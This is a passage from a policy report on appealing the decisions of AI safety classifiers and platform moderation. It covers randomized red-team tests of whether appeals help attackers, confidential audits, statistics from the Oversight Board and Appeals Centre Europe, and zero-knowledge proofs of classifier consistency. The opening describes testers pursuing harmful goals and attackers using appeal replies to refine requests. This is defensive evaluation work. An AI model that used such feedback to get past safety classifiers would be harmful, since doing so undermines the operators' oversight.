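An operator can test whether appeals help attackers by randomly dividing skilled testers into two groups and letting only one group appeal. Each group gets the same accounts, a budget of $100,000 and 500 harmful goals to attempt. In an invented example, the group without appeals achieves 100 goals and the group with appeals achieves 140. Appeals have cut the cost of a success from $1,000 to about $710 and raised the success rate by eight percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about three to 13. That result would show that appeals help attackers. With only 50 goals per group, the same success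 rates would give 10 successes and 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The operator should also compare how many flags and accounts each group used per success, because these limit real attackers more than money does.

The operator then needs to know where the extra successes came from. If reviewers granted harmful appeals, the operator needs better reviewers or stricter evidence requirements. If testers used the replies to improve their ordinary requests, the operator should shorten the replies or send them in batches.

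A small effect may be acceptable for insults but not for biological weapons, so before seeing the result, the operator should decide how much extra risk it will accept. If the test finds no difference, that is reassuring only about attackers whose skill and resources are similar to the testers'. The test should use the full appeals process, including its real delays.

### Auditors under confidentiality

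Every test so far depends on the operator to run it honestly and publish bad results. Agarwal and colleagues note that the organisation being measured usually controls the sample size, the grouping of cases and the standard for granting appeals, and that a smaller audit is less likely to produce an embarrassing finding. They argue that someone outside the organisation should set these in advance.

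An outside auditor can check appeal decisions without publishing anything about how the classifier works. The auditor could draw a random sample from the complete log, read the cases on the operator's own computers under a confidentiality agreement, and release only totals. An attacker who reads that 120 of 1,000 refused appeals should have been granted learns nothing about any particular wording. To judge the cases, the auditor needs the content, the rule and the reviewer's notes, but not the classifier's weights or threshold. The auditor should draw the sample because an operator that chose the cases could leave out the embarrassing ones.

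Outsiders can also compare a company's published documents. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn compared Instagram's transparency reports, statements of reasons, risk assessment and independent audit. They found that platforms report accuracy under labels such as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate", which don't mean the same thing. Discrepancies between documents show where to ask questions, but not how many decisions were wrong.

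User privacy is a harder obstacle than trade secrets. According to Black Belt News Network, YouTube said it refused to send content to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The centre had been able to decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. An appellant can consent to sharing their own case, but a random audit also covers people who never appealed. Auditors can reduce the privacy risk by reading those cases on the operator's premises, with names removed.

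### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, reviews a selection of appeals about Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Board's rulings on whether to remove or restore content are binding, but its recommendations about Meta's rules are not, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to the company's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). A response doesn't necessarily mean that Meta did what the Board asked.

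The Board chooses its cases, so the share of decisions it overturns is a poor measure of how often Meta makes mistakes in ordinary cases. The Board is better suited to finding unclear rules and unfair procedures. In December 2026 it took up Meta's decision to disable an Instagram account that had a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026). The Board will use the case to examine how Meta disables accounts, having already raised due process concerns about this. Its review could help many more people than the one account holder.

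### Appeals Centre Europe

Independent settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act handle far more cases. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counted 11 certified bodies in September 2026. All were free for users, and platforms paid regardless of the outcome.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how much an overturn rate depends on which decisions it includes. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and judges it against the platform's own rules. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. These are its results for April 2025 to March 2026:

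| Decisions included | Number | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| All, including defaults | 10,285 | 88% |
| All where the centre reviewed the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Posts the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Posts the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The first row is nearly meaningless as a measure of quality, because 7,378 of those decisions were defaults made without anyone looking at the content. The third row covers users who wanted someone else's post taken down, so it concerns harmful material that the platform missed. Only the last two rows are about wrongful enforcement.

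Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) shows that the overall rate for reviewed content rose to 74% in the latest figures, which cover October 2025 to September 2026. The centre received 43,000 disputes in that year. More than 19,600 initially appeared eligible, and reviewers saw the content in nearly 5,000 decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026).

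Scams that platforms had left up explain only part of the increase. The centre decided against the platform in 86% of more than 1,000 such cases. Without those cases, the rate would still be about 71%. The rest of the rise could be due to worse decisions by platforms, stronger cases or a change in which content platforms agreed to send.

The 74% rate can't be read as platforms' overall error rate, because few users take a dispute this far, and those who do probably have better cases than most. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures showing that people contested about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. The settlement bodies' caseload is tiny by comparison. The bodies' results are useful mainly as evidence that platforms' internal reviews miss mistakes. They don't count as admissions in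 the bounding method, because the platform may still disagree.

The centre has had the least success with account suspensions, where people have the most to lose. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, and more than 5,000 were eligible. To judge a suspension, it asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms often said they couldn't find the post, or sent something else, such as the user's profile description. Operators could avoid this problem by saving the relevant content with every ban.

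The centre's November report says that Google supplied two of more than 850 items requested, and that Meta showed some improvement on suspensions. Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy, because the decisions aren't binding, and the centre says it is unclear how often platforms carry them out. In one successful case, a Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

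Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fee system now rewards quantity over quality. A body that gets paid whoever wins has a reason to attract as many users as possible, and a reputation for siding with users would help it do so. There is no direct evidence that this incentive has affected the centre's decisions. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, concludes that the system is working and still developing. It lists five problem areas: fees, eligibility, the exchange of information, telling users that the option exists, and carrying out decisions.

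The centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision in the year to March 2026, and has since cut its average by two weeks. That is still too slow to help an attacker much, but most people blocked by a private chatbot can't take their case there.

### Proving that everyone faced the same classifier

An auditor can check what a classifier decided, but a user may still suspect that the company used a different classifier on her. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a cryptographic way for an organisation to prove that it applied one fixed set of rules to everyone, without revealing the rules.

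The proof has two parts. The first is a commitment, a short string of characters that the organisation calculates from its classifier and publishes in advance. The string reveals nothing about the classifier, but the organisation can't later claim that it came from a different one. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation using the hidden classifier gave a particular result, and reveals nothing else about the classifier.

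In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for decisions that come with explanations, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. The bank commits to its model once. For each application, it returns the decision, a list of how much each factor counted, and a proof that both came from the committed model. The bank produces the list with a version of LIME, which tests many slightly altered copies of the application. A dishonest bank could choose copies that made its decision look fair, so the customer and the bank each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine which copies are tested.

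With standard LIME, creating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Creating one for a more elaborate kind of explanation took nearly five minutes. The standard LIME proof was about 13 kilobytes and took about 0.12 seconds to check. If each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals needed a 1.5-minute proof, three such servers could produce them in six months.

But the neural networks in these tests had only about 500 to 700 adjustable numbers each, while a classifier built on a language model can have billions. The tests are therefore a poor guide to the resources needed to produce a proof for a modern safety classifier. Proving only the verdict would be much easier than proving an explanation, because each explanation required the model's results on 300 altered copies of the input. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier systems that prove only a model's output, including one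 for a network with 512 layers.

A valid proof shows that the operator was consistent, but not that it was right. If a classifier blocks every question about growing mushrooms, the proof confirms only that it applied the same rule to everyone. Yadav and colleagues also warn that a company could train a model to discriminate while producing innocent-looking explanations, and their proof wouldn't detect it. The proof wouldn't cover anything outside the commitment either, such as a decision by a human reviewer or a stricter threshold for certain accounts.

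Zero-knowledge proofs also don't make a classifier harder to probe, because an attacker still sees every verdict and any explanation that comes with it.

A simpler arrangement would combine a cryptographic commitment with a confidential auditor. The operator publishes a commitment to each version of its classifier, thresholds and rulebook. When a user disputes a decision, the auditor confirms that the stored version matches the commitment and reruns the disputed request on it. This takes little computing even for a large classifier, and the same auditor can judge whether the decision was right. However, the user has to trust the auditor, which isn't necessary with a zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check.
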